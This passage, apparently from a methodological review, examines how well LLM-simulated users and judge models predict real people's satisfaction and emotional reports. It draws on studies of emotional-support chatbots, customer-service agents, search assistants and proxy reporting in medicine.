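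Consistency is still worth testing, because a simulated patient that failed the test would be useless. The 0.61 suggests that negative core beliefs carry over less well, possibly because the questionnaire for them, the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale, covers more than the feeling of being worthless. For depression, the rank correlation was 0.87, but agreement on clinical severity categories had a kappa of only 0.33. The model put the patients in roughly the right order but often placed them in a different category from the assigned one.

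The starting values have some outside support, since the researchers based them on clinical studies and the same survey they used for the personas. The questionnaire check does not add to that support.

It also doesn't show that an assigned state reaches the conversation. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, found that an assigned trait can hardly show there at all. They gave each simulated hotel or restaurant customer one of ten personality traits. When a model answered a personality questionnaire from the description of someone closed to new experiences, it scored 4.67 out of 5 in the intended direction. Judge models then read the customers' conversations, named the three most visible traits and rated each from 1 to 5, with omitted traits counting as 0. Customers assigned the closed trait averaged 0.08 for it. They wrote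 only about seven words per message, and the judge models tended to name emotional stability or agreeableness instead. Extraverted customers, by contrast, averaged 4.92 for extraversion. These are traits, not feelings, but a quiet patient's hopelessness could fail to show in a transcript in the same way.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* has a circularity problem of its own. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the simulated user's final emotion score reflects the quality of the relationship. DeepSeek-V3 read the same simulated user's inner thoughts and rated how well they fitted 12 statements from a short form of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, which asks about qualities such as a helper's empathy and sincerity. Chatbots with higher emotion scores also had higher inventory ratings (overall correlation 0.82).

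DeepSeek-V3 was also the default model for playing the user, so it was grading thoughts it had written to explain the emotion score. Thoughts written to explain a score will tend to match it, even if the score is wrong about how a person would feel. The 0.82 does show that the scores and the thoughts fit together, so the scores aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a person would have had those thoughts.

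In another check, DeepSeek-V3 rated the dialogues themselves for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection, and the ratings correlated at 0.79 with the emotion score. This is somewhat better evidence, because a dialogue includes the chatbot's words. But if DeepSeek-V3 rates flattery as warmth when it plays the user, it will probably do the same as a judge. Using a judge model from another developer would have been an easy way to improve the check, and using human readers would have improved it more.

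### What readers think the user felt

Zhang and colleagues gave four annotators the same information as the model at 100 points in conversations and asked only whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. On average, the annotators agreed with the model 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is real evidence about what readers attribute to the user, but the annotators had only two options, and 85% would be less impressive if most of the changes went in the same direction. The annotators also saw the model's predictions and explanations and called them reasonable 89.5% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence because it is easier to accept an explanation than to arrive at it independently.

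The therapy study had a similar review, in which nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use each rated the realism of three or four patients. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The reviewers saw the persona and the state log as well as the transcript, so they were partly judging whether the three were consistent. One reviewer noticed a patient who was supposed to be ready for change but sounded hopeless in the session. Showing reviewers only the transcript and asking them to estimate the patient's hopelessness would reveal how often this happens.

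Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tested readers more directly. They studied whether a booking assistant should adapt to the user's personality, using judge models to compare pairs of conversations with the same kind of user. For 175 pairs, two human annotators also chose the assistant that the user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". The annotators agreed with each other on 47% of the pairs (kappa 0.19) and with the judge models 59% of the time (kappa 0.34). Ties explain some of the disagreement, because annotators chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while the two judge models did so for only 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Without ties, kappa was 0.30 between the annotators and 0.53 between the annotators and the judge models.

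It may seem strange that people agreed with a machine more than with one another, but noisy readers would produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that every pair has a majority answer and that each annotator independently gives it with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Without ties, the annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time, which implies that $p$ is about 0.775. A judge model that always gave the majority answer would agree with an individual annotator 77.5% of the time. The actual judge model agreed 76.3% of the time. The calculation is rough, because some pairs are harder than others, but it suggests that a better judge model would have agreed with annotators only slightly more often. On many of these pairs, readers don't share an opinion that a judge model could match.

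Shoaeinaeini and colleagues call the result "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction", because no real user with the personality in question rated anything. They also instructed both the annotators and the judge models to ignore whether the booking succeeded, which a real traveller left without a room would find hard to do.

Readers don't always disagree this much. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of simulated task-oriented conversations, three people independently rated the user's satisfaction in 150 transcripts. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and two judge models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. Agreement was probably higher because it is easier to tell a smooth session from a disastrous one than to choose between two conversations with the same kind of user and the same underlying model. A developer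 comparing two versions of a chatbot usually faces the harder task.

Readers may also rely on a narrow set of clues. In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026) generated 5,200 conversations in which simulated customers shopped for phones and phone plans. Three people rated satisfaction in 104 of them, and a judge model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their average rating. The correlation with a single rater would probably be lower, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

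Krawczyk and colleagues then trained one model on the text of the conversations and another on statistics about them, such as the number of offers and acceptances. Both models' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings. The most influential statistic for predicting the judge model's ratings was the number of accepted offers minus cancellations, per turn. Whether and how quickly a customer bought something apparently predicts readers' opinions of the customer's satisfaction quite well. Buying is a sensible clue to satisfaction in a shop, but real customers sometimes buy things to end a conversation, and here the customer was a language model whose willingness to buy depended on its instructions.

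The closest comparison to Ruth's case is *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. One model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 personas. The simulated user received a full description of a task, asked for help in the persona's own words, and finally rated its satisfaction in character from 1 to 5. A fresh copy of the same model gave an outside rating, and two human annotators also rated 990 of the results.

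The annotators agreed more with the outside judge (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the personas' own ratings (0.37 and 0.44). Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Li and colleagues point out that the persona rates the result against the full task description, which the annotators were told not to consult. That can't be the whole explanation, because the outside judge was also given the description, though it was told to judge by what this particular person had said and who they were.

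In 138 sessions, the simulated user asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped before the final step. The simulated users gave an average rating of 3.69, which fell to 1.86 after the program showed them that nothing on the website had changed. The hidden task description called for the final step, so they marked the agent down for doing what they had asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat the earlier rating as the better measure of whether the agent served the user.

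Agreement with readers is one test of a rating. Another is how well it distinguishes successful sessions from failed ones, and the personas' own ratings did this better than the outside judge's. A developer who cares about the hidden goal may reasonably prefer the personas' ratings.

### What a real person would have answered

None of these studies could compare readers' judgments with the user's own report, because the user was simulated. Even if every reader agreed that Ruth felt understood, their agreement would only show how readers interpret the transcript. It would be evidence about real passengers only if readers can usually tell from a transcript what passengers would report. Researchers can test that only on conversations that real people had and rated.

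Even a reader who always judges real transcripts correctly might misjudge Ruth's, because a real passenger might not have written what she did. A real passenger might have mentioned the funeral in her first message, or given up when the chatbot asked for her booking number again. If simulated users put up with more than real ones do, a judge model that reads their transcripts correctly will still produce ratings that are too high for real users. To find out whether they do, researchers need real people to attempt the same tasks, like the 451 participants who played airline and retail customers for Zhou, Sun and colleagues.

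The phrase "a real person of that description" is also ambiguous. Ruth's persona consists of an age, a ticket, a funeral and a short temper, and many passengers could fit it. Some would answer 2 and others 5. A single rating can't be right or wrong until the evaluator decides whether it stands for the average, the most common answer or the answer of one passenger drawn at random. If half would answer 1 and the other half 5, a rating of 3 is correct as an average, even though no passenger would give it.

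A more detailed persona narrows the range of answers but makes the claim harder to check. The personas in PersonaCUABench have 37 attributes each, and a researcher would struggle to recruit even one person who matches all of them. Comparing groups is more practical. The airline could collect ratings for several hundred simulated passengers and several hundred real ones with a similar mix of ages and reasons for travel, and see whether the two sets of ratings have the same average and spread.

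## How well can an outside reader recover what real people report?

In several studies, real people rated conversations they had held, and a human or model then guessed each rating from the transcript. The guesses were better than chance but often wrong for individual people.

### Real support sessions, rated by the people who had them

EmoHarbor, the emotional-support benchmark, includes the test closest to Ruth's case, because it applies the method for simulated users to real ones. Fifty participants each discussed a personal problem with five chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each session lasted at least ten turns, and the participant then rated it from 1 to 5 on ten scales. For mood improvement, 1 meant the user's mood had become much worse, 3 meant a smooth conversation with no emotional change, and 5 meant a large improvement with evident relief. Ye and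 colleagues interviewed the participants to exclude those who had not taken the task seriously, which left 183 dialogues.

When the benchmark runs on simulated users, an agent called the User Thinker writes the state log. After each chatbot reply, it writes one to three short sentences of private thoughts about whether the reply acknowledged the user's feelings, whether it helped with the problem, and whether the user wants to go on. The User Talker writes the user's messages, and its prompt allows it to complain, disagree or leave. The User Evaluator reads the profile, the dialogue and all the private thoughts before it fills in the scales. Its prompt warns it against lenient or middling scores.

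The validation test needed no Talker, because real participants had written the messages. The Thinker invented thoughts that the participant might have had at each turn. Four judge models then rated every dialogue three times, first from the transcript alone, then with the participant's profile added, and then with the invented thoughts added as well. The profile included the participant's age, occupation, personality, problem and hopes for the conversation.

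| Scale | Transcript | Transcript and profile | Transcript, profile and invented thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood improvement | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Problem resolution | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Adaptive strategies | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Empathy | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

*Pearson correlations between the ratings of one judge model, Qwen3-235B, and the participants' own ratings, for six of the ten scales.*

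Averaged over all ten scales and four judge models, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.38 with the profile and to 0.45 with the invented thoughts. The profile and the thoughts help most on scales that depend on what the particular person needed. They make little difference to the safety ratings, which depend more on what the chatbot wrote.

A correlation of 0.61 means that the judge model's ratings account for about 37% of the variation in the participants' ratings. A more practical measure is how often the judge model would put two randomly chosen sessions in the same order as the participants did. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true of a five-point scale, the probability for a correlation $r$ is

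$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

This gives 64% for the transcript alone, 68% with the profile and 71% with the invented thoughts, compared with 50% by chance. Ye and colleagues consider correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 usable. That seems fair for detecting a large difference between two groups of sessions, but correlations of this size are too weak for deciding whether a particular participant left feeling better.

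The paper gives no margins of error. If the 183 dialogues were independent, the 95% interval around 0.61 would run from about 0.51 to 0.69, and the true interval is probably wider because each person contributed several dialogues. The increase from 0.54 to 0.61 could therefore be due to chance. However, adding the thoughts raised the correlation in 33 of the 40 combinations of judge model and scale, lowered it in three and left four unchanged. This pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, although the 40 results aren't independent because they all come from the same dialogues.

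Ordinary customers might also be harder to predict than these participants, who had studied the evaluation guidelines and some sample dialogues before they began. That training, which ordinary customers don't get, should have brought the participants' use of the scales closer to the judge models'.

### Why would invented thoughts help?

The profile helps because it contains facts about the person that the conversation may not reveal. The invented thoughts add no such facts, since the Thinker had no access to what the participant really thought and worked from material that the judge model could also read. Any real improvement from them must therefore come from using the same information better.

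The thoughts may help by making the judge model pay attention to each reply. A model that reads twenty or more messages at once may give too much weight to a friendly ending, whereas the thoughts also record a reaction to the useless advice in the middle. They also add a second model's reading, since the Thinker runs on GPT-4o and none of the four judge models does, and two imperfect readings combined are usually more accurate than one.

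Another possible explanation for the correlation is the Thinker's prompt, which lists things users may dislike, such as wordy replies, bullet points, professional jargon and overly general advice. It also includes an instruction not to be positive at every turn. If the participants disliked the same things, the thoughts would give the judge model a useful list of common complaints, and the correlation would rise even if the thoughts contained nothing specific to the individual participant.

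Researchers could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by giving the judge model the list of complaints without the thoughts, or by replacing the thoughts with turn-by-turn notes from a neutral observer. If either worked as well, the simulated thoughts would be unnecessary.

The higher correlation doesn't show that the invented thoughts resemble what the participants were thinking, though a developer who only wants better predictions can use the thoughts without knowing why they work. To test the resemblance, researchers would have to ask participants for their reactions after each reply, which would interrupt the conversation. In the validation test, the higher correlation is evidence that the thoughts improve predictions because the participants' ratings were independent of them. With simulated users, the inference is still circular because their messages come from the same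 invented thoughts.

### How well do human readers do?

To interpret a judge model's correlation of 0.61, we need to know what correlation human readers reach. Ye and colleagues compared only models, not human readers, with the participants, so that benchmark has to come from other studies.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected conversations between people looking for information and a search assistant. A person played the assistant because the systems of the time weren't good enough. Over 45 days in late 2021 and early 2022, 51 users at a university brought their own questions, and 25 others searched the web and replied, producing 1,131 usable dialogues. Soon after each dialogue, the user rated their satisfaction with every turn and with the whole session, from 0 to 4. Nine outside annotators,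 in groups of three, later rated dialogues on the same scale and were told to put themselves in the user's place.

When all three annotators gave a session the same rating, the user's rating matched it 62% of the time. When two agreed and the third differed, the user's rating matched the majority in 48% of sessions, the third annotator in 37%, and neither in 15%. A majority vote therefore discards a rating that is not much less likely to match the user's than the one it keeps.

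Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" (3) and "highly satisfied" (4). If these count as the same answer, the match rate rises to 91% for unanimous ratings and 68% for majority ratings. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so if most users were satisfied, an annotator who always answered "satisfied" would also score high.

The annotators then reconsidered the sessions on which they had disagreed, first alone, then after seeing one another's ratings, and finally in a discussion. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but their agreement with the users hardly changed. The median of the annotators' original ratings matched the user's rating in 33% of sessions, and neither the discussion nor a senior annotator who settled the disputes raised this above 38%. With the top two grades merged, the match rate started at 62% and reached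 at most 66%.

The 33% almost certainly covers only the sessions that went to revision, which are the hard ones. That would explain why it looks inconsistent with the higher figures for unanimous and majority ratings. The negative kappa also suggests this, because removing every unanimous session from a sample pushes kappa below zero.

Researchers validating judge models often have annotators discuss their disagreements and then treat the agreed labels as the truth. This study gives reason for caution, because discussion brought the annotators to almost perfect agreement but added very little information about the users. Agreement that readers reach independently is more informative, although it also tends to occur in easier sessions.

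People use rating scales differently, so Chu and colleagues also compared pairs of sessions to which the same user had given different ratings. Before any revision, the annotators ranked the two sessions in the same order as the user 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the three annotators' opinions. The best correlation for mood improvement in EmoHarbor implies a similar figure, 71%. The comparison is rough because the conversations and rating scales differ, but it suggests that judge models are not far behind human readers.

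A further experiment shows that readers go wrong mainly in judging individual turns. The task was to predict which of two sessions the user had found satisfying, so guessing would be right half the time. The annotators' original session ratings were right 65% of the time. A model that combined their ratings of individual turns with information about when users continued or left reached 70%. The same kind of model using the users' own turn ratings reached 88%.

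Most of the error comes from judging how the user took each reply. Once researchers know that, working out the overall verdict is fairly easy. The 88% is somewhat inflated, because users rated the turns and the session in one sitting and may have kept their answers consistent. Still, recovering a state log that changes after every reply requires judging how the user took each one, which human readers did badly.

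### Models against people on emotions

The best direct comparison between human and model readers uses social media posts instead of conversations. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 people in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own posts. For each post, they marked any number of emotions from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

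The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare majority votes with the author's own labels for each emotion. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both people and models, so even the highest agreement was less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
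| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

*Averages over emotions. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found, and F1 combines the two.*

The models did better than people on most emotions because they found more of the emotions that the authors had marked. When the models named an emotion, they were right about as often as people were. Similar readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Relief was hard for both models and people to identify, which matters for customer service because relief may be the main thing a passenger feels after a difficult rebooking.

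Readers who resembled the author did slightly better than those who didn't. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant improvement, but the median F1 stayed at 0.4. Profiles helped more in EmoHarbor, probably because they described the person's problem and goals as well as their demographics. In Ruth's case, knowing about the funeral probably helps a reader much more than knowing that she is 61.

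The posts that readers got right tended to state the emotion outright, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post love, excitement and optimism, but little in the text pointed to that specific combination. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts whose wording looked emotional.

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The task may be harder than inferring answers to a satisfaction survey because a post can lack the context that a whole conversation supplies. But the writers reported what they thought their posts expressed, which should be easier for readers to recover than a feeling the writers kept private. The low agreement on this arguably easier question is discouraging for inferring whether a user would report "I felt understood".

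### Answering for a patient

Medicine faced this problem long before language models existed, because some patients are too young or too ill to answer a questionnaire. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes distinguishes proxy reports, in which someone else answers as if they were the patient, from observer reports, in which someone describes what they have seen. The agency discourages proxy reports, particularly for symptoms that only the patient can know. For example, a parent can report that a baby is crying but cannot validly report how intense the baby's pain is.

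An in-character rating is a proxy report in this sense. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the airline should replace "I felt understood" with items an observer can verify from the transcript, such as whether Ruth had to repeat her booking number. The airline would then lose the item it cares about most.

In a 1992 review of studies on quality of life, Sprangers and Aaronson concluded that relatives and health professionals rate patients more accurately when asked about something concrete and observable. Walking and washing, for example, are easier to report for another person than sadness or pain. Relatives and professionals also tended to rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients did.

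In EmoHarbor, Qwen3-235B's ratings from the transcript alone had a correlation of 0.43 with participants' ratings for both mood improvement and safety, although safety should be much easier to observe. This may be because the safety ratings varied too little. If nearly every session is safe, most people answer 4 or 5, and small differences in how they use those two scores can produce a low correlation even when everyone agrees that nothing went wrong.

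The EmoHarbor results also support giving the reader more information about the person, which seems to support in-character ratings. This doesn't really contradict the drug regulator's position. A company that wants to state on its drug's label that patients felt less pain needs to hear it from patients, and a good guess made in a patient's name could too easily be mistaken for a report. But a developer who wants to predict survey answers can accept a proxy, provided they publish the result as a prediction.

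A spouse acting as a health proxy has usually watched the patient for years and sees them outside the clinic, while a judge model has a page of text and perhaps a profile. So even modest agreement between patients and their relatives does not guarantee similar agreement when a model judges transcripts.

### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Looking for signs of satisfaction in what the user writes next is easier than filling in a whole questionnaire. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* for a sample drawn from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. For each selected message, GPT-5 read up to ten earlier messages and the two that followed, then judged whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the reply, answering "good", "bad" or "unknown".

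Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. By topic, the ratio of good to bad interactions was above seven for self-expression, which includes chitchat and talk about relationships, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for making or analysing images and other media.

These ratios don't measure the share of satisfied users, because they miss people who send no next message, whether the answer was useless or perfect. What people write next also depends on the topic. Someone chatting about their weekend has many occasions to sound pleased, while a programmer whose code now runs may just paste in the next error.

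Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers against human labels on public chat logs and also compared the quality classifier with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only the ratings show what users themselves reported, because the people who labelled the logs had not taken part in the conversations. A critique by Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the annotators hardly agreed with one another on interaction quality. If so, their labels are a poor standard for any classifier, and the users' ratings matter even more.

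The "unknown" option is worth copying. Nam and colleagues had annotators label programmers' satisfaction by first reading the programmer's message and, if it was ambiguous, the messages around it. The annotators could also check the assistant's next reply, since an apology there might be a clue. If they still had no definite answer after about three minutes, they marked the turn "Cannot Judge". Their instructions were to label how satisfied the user seemed, regardless of whether the code was correct.

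Judge models that fill in questionnaires usually have to choose a number. The User Evaluator in EmoHarbor, for instance, must return a score from 1 to 5 on all ten scales. If the transcript contains no evidence about whether the user felt understood, the model still returns a score, and readers can't tell a guess of 3 from a well-supported 3. Researchers could allow the model to answer "can't tell" and report how often it did. Some sessions would then have missing scores, and these might well be the ones with quiet, unhappy users, so the average of the remaining scores would need careful interpretation.

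### What the transcript leaves out

Some of the disagreement between readers and users comes from misreading, which better models can reduce, and the rest comes from things that aren't in the text.

Expectations probably matter most. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations of a language model reflect their expectations more than its performance. Two passengers may rate the same reply differently because one had heard that the chatbot was excellent and the other had expected to wait an hour on the phone. Unless they mention these expectations, a reader cannot tell which passenger held which.

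Readers also disagree about how users address the chatbot, which is another possible source of clues. In the same study, three annotators labelled 100 messages as collaborative or directive, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.51). An automatic classifier's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 across three tasks. How cooperative a message sounds is at least visible in the text, but what the writer expected is not.

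The user's earlier mood is especially important for judging change. A man who arrives in despair and leaves sad has improved a good deal, but a reader may notice only that he is sad. The profiles in EmoHarbor described the user's emotional state, which may be one reason they raised Qwen3-235B's correlation for mood improvement from 0.43 to 0.54. Readers can't reliably infer the earlier mood from a transcript, so a developer who tests with real users could take a few seconds to ask for a mood rating before the session as well as after it.

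Silence is hard to interpret even when the log records it. In the search conversations that Chu and colleagues studied, satisfied users stayed longer, averaging 3.15 assistant turns per session compared with 2.62 for dissatisfied users. In other chat logs, users leave because they have what they came for, so an early exit can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the product. Transcripts usually don't record delays. Two of the search users gave low ratings because the assistant was slow to reply, but an annotator reading the messages doesn't experience that delay.

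These two cases come from a closer look at 33 search sessions in which the user's and annotators' ratings differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the user's rating was lower. The most common reason users gave, in eight sessions, was that the replies were too short to contain enough useful information. In three sessions, users said the replies were too long, and others objected to one-sided answers, an aggressive tone or outdated information. In eight of the 29, the user gave no reason.

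Most of these are small irritations, which outsiders easily underestimate. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience with AI assistants, found something similar when it sorted positive and negative feedback by cause. Users mostly praised accuracy, depth and solved problems, and mostly complained about friction, such as wordiness, unfinished tasks and misunderstood requests. A reader who checks whether the answer was correct will notice what pleased people more readily than what annoyed them.

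Politeness hides some of this annoyance. When Ruth writes "Fine. Thanks.", she may be content, or she may be ending a conversation she has had enough of. A real customer can later say which in a survey, but people can be polite in surveys too. In one of the 33 search sessions, the user's suggestions for improvement matched the annotators' criticisms, yet the user gave a high rating. The annotators failed to predict that rating, although they may have understood the user's opinion of the replies well.

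So a reader can disagree with a self-report without being mistaken. People also answer inconsistently, which limits how well any reader can do. Suppose participants rated the same session twice, with no memory of their first answers, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.7. Even a reader who knew everyone's true feelings could then reach a correlation of only about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with a single set of answers. The 0.7 is invented, and few studies of chatbots measure the real value. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how far above 0.61 a better judge model could score.

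### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A reader can predict individuals badly and still get the average right, or the other way round. Suppose five passengers rate a chatbot 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.

| Source | Ratings | Average | Correlation with passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2.0 | – |
| Reader A | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Reader B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | Undefined, because the ratings never vary |

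Reader A ranks passengers correctly by how satisfied they were with an airline's chatbot, but rates everyone a point too high. Reader B gets the average right but can't tell which passengers liked the chatbot. The airline should use Reader A if it wants to call back its unhappiest customers, and Reader B if it wants to publish an average.

The correlations from EmoHarbor are all of the kind on which Reader A does well. Even a perfect correlation would be possible if the judge models scored every session a full point too high. The correlations also pool sessions with five different chatbots, so part of the agreement may reflect the fact that some chatbots were plainly better than others. A judge model could detect those differences without understanding any individual user. That would be fine for a developer who only wants to rank chatbots. Comparing the participants' average for each chatbot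 with the judge model's average would test the ranking directly, though the result would be rough with only five chatbots.

The emotion study shows that a reader can be better at labelling individual posts and still misjudge how common the emotions are overall. For any single emotion, recall divided by precision equals the number of posts the reader labelled with it divided by the number the posts' authors labelled with it. Applying this to the averages gives approximate ratios of 1.3 for the language models and 0.8 for human readers similar to the authors. The models were better at reading individual posts, but they would have overstated how common the emotions were by roughly a third, while the similar readers would have understated it by roughly a quarter.

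In the search study, readers seem to overestimate how happy users were, at least when they are badly wrong. Users were less happy than readers thought in 29 of the 33 largest disagreements. Health proxies err in the opposite direction. Evaluators have no general rule for adjusting a reader's scores, so they have to measure the size and direction of the error for each kind of conversation.

When the same judge model rates two versions of a chatbot, such errors cancel out only if it overrates both by the same amount. Suppose the airline's new chatbot gives much shorter replies than the old one. Users in the search study disliked short replies that outside readers found acceptable. If the judge model also misses this dislike, it will overrate the new chatbot by more than the old one, and the airline may switch to a chatbot that its passengers like less. A few hundred real ratings of the old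 chatbot wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge model's error changed when the replies got shorter. The airline would need some real ratings of the new one too.

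## Do simulated users rate a session as real users do?

Simulated users usually don't rate a session as real users do. In the studies that have checked, ratings of simulated sessions tend to be higher than real people's, but they can still be used to distinguish clearly good chatbots from clearly bad ones. The size of the error varies a lot, partly because it can come from two separate sources.

### Two errors that add up

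Simulated passengers may have different conversations with a chatbot than real ones do, for example because they complain less. The judge model may then misread whatever conversation it gets. Let $\bar{m}_{\text{sim}}$ be the judge model's average rating of simulated conversations, $\bar{m}_{\text{real}}$ its average rating of real users' conversations, and $\bar{u}_{\text{real}}$ the average rating that those real users gave. The total error is then

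$$\bar{m}_{\text{sim}} - \bar{u}_{\text{real}} = (\bar{m}_{\text{sim}} - \bar{m}_{\text{real}}) + (\bar{m}_{\text{real}} - \bar{u}_{\text{real}})$$

The first bracket is the conversation error, which is how much the judge model's average changes when simulated users replace real ones. The second is the reading error, which is how far the judge model is from what real users reported about the same conversations. Suppose the airline collects these averages for "I felt understood":

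| Who rates which conversations | Average |
|---|---|
| Real passengers rate their own conversations | 3.0 |
| The judge model rates the same conversations | 3.4 |
| The judge model rates simulated conversations | 4.1 |

The simulated score is 1.1 points too high, of which 0.7 is conversation error and 0.4 is reading error.

The two errors can also cancel. If the simulated passengers were ruder than real ones and the judge model rated their sessions 3.0, the total error would be zero until someone changed one of the models.

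Evaluators often don't have a figure like the 3.4, because it requires real conversations that the users themselves rated. The judge model might also misread simulated text in ways it doesn't misread real text, and the sum would include that misreading as conversation error.

### When models rate conversations that people had

The reading error is clearest in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues. Its 451 participants formed three groups that each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations with one agent, GPT-5.2. Participants answered eight questions, each with three to five options. These covered efficiency, flow, willingness to use the agent again, whether the agent completed the task, whether it asked too many clarifying questions, how much effort the answers took, whether it felt human-like, and how good it was overall. None covered feeling understood, so Ruth's question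 has no direct counterpart.

Language models also answered the survey and, according to the paper, rated the same interactions as people did. One of the paper's extra checks is consistent with this. The researchers replaced the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and had five simulated users hold new conversations, but the models' scores for agreement with people's ratings stayed identical to the first decimal. The differences between the models' ratings and people's are therefore errors in reading the conversations, and don't include any that simulated users would have added by behaving differently from people.

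The paper looks most closely at GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. On average, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a question with three options ("no", "partially" and "yes"). Since GPT-5.1 can't have averaged above "yes", people must have averaged below "partially". Its average was also 0.83 points higher than people's on a five-option question about willingness to use the agent again, and its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

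Part of the gap in human-likeness may come from the interface, which also showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use. Some participants said this made the replies seem long-winded. Seeing an agent's database searches will also make it seem less like a person, even if its sentences sound natural.

The study's screening of participants probably also makes the reading error look too small. The researchers kept only sessions that passed a review by GPT-5, which was instructed to check how well the participant had played the customer and whether the survey answers reflected the conversation. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also remove a participant who honestly disliked a session that looked fine in the transcript. In a check of 51 sessions against one researcher's labels, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher would have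 kept.

Training may reduce the reading error. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) describes simulated users that write a hidden evaluation of each reply before they answer it. The evaluation contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a verdict on whether the chatbot followed the instruction, a planned reaction (critique, praise or neither) and, for a critique or praise, a few words of feedback.

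The training data came from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody had recorded what those users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred it from each user's next message. It found criticism in 14% of the turns and praise in 1%. The simulated user was then trained to produce the evaluation without seeing the next message.

The researchers tested the simulated users' ratings on 909 real conversations from the dataset in *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In that dataset, 107 crowdworkers used nine AI assistants, either for tutoring on a maths problem or for help writing a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Each simulated user's rating was the average of its ratings across turns.

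| Gemma 3 model (2025), by number of parameters | Prompted to act as the user | Trained with hidden evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

*Rank correlations with the users' own ratings.*

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the gain for the largest could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from document writing. None of the three differences for maths tutoring was statistically significant. A second family of models, Qwen2.5, showed a similar pattern, with significant overall gains at 3 and 7 billion parameters but not at 14 billion.

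The trained models all had correlations near 0.4, while the prompted ones improved with size. Training may therefore give small models an ability that larger ones already have, so a developer who uses a leading model might gain nothing from it. A correlation of 0.4 is also low. By the rough formula used earlier for pairs of sessions, a model with that correlation would put two sessions in the right order about 63% of the time.

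Naous and colleagues also report higher agreement on a second test, but the "user ratings" in that test were Gemini's estimates. So only the test on the 909 conversations compares the models with what people reported. That test doesn't test for the conversation error, because real people wrote every message.

### Customers who make things easy

The conversation error depends on how simulated users behave. Zhou and colleagues found large differences between people and the 31 models that played the customer. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. GPT-4o used a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks" in 49% of its messages, while people used one in 15% of theirs.

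In one airline task, the agent looked up a booking that didn't match the customer's trip. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised for not knowing the right booking number and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to the booking it had found. A judge model would find the human irritated and the simulated customer helpful, although the agent had made the same kind of mistake with both.

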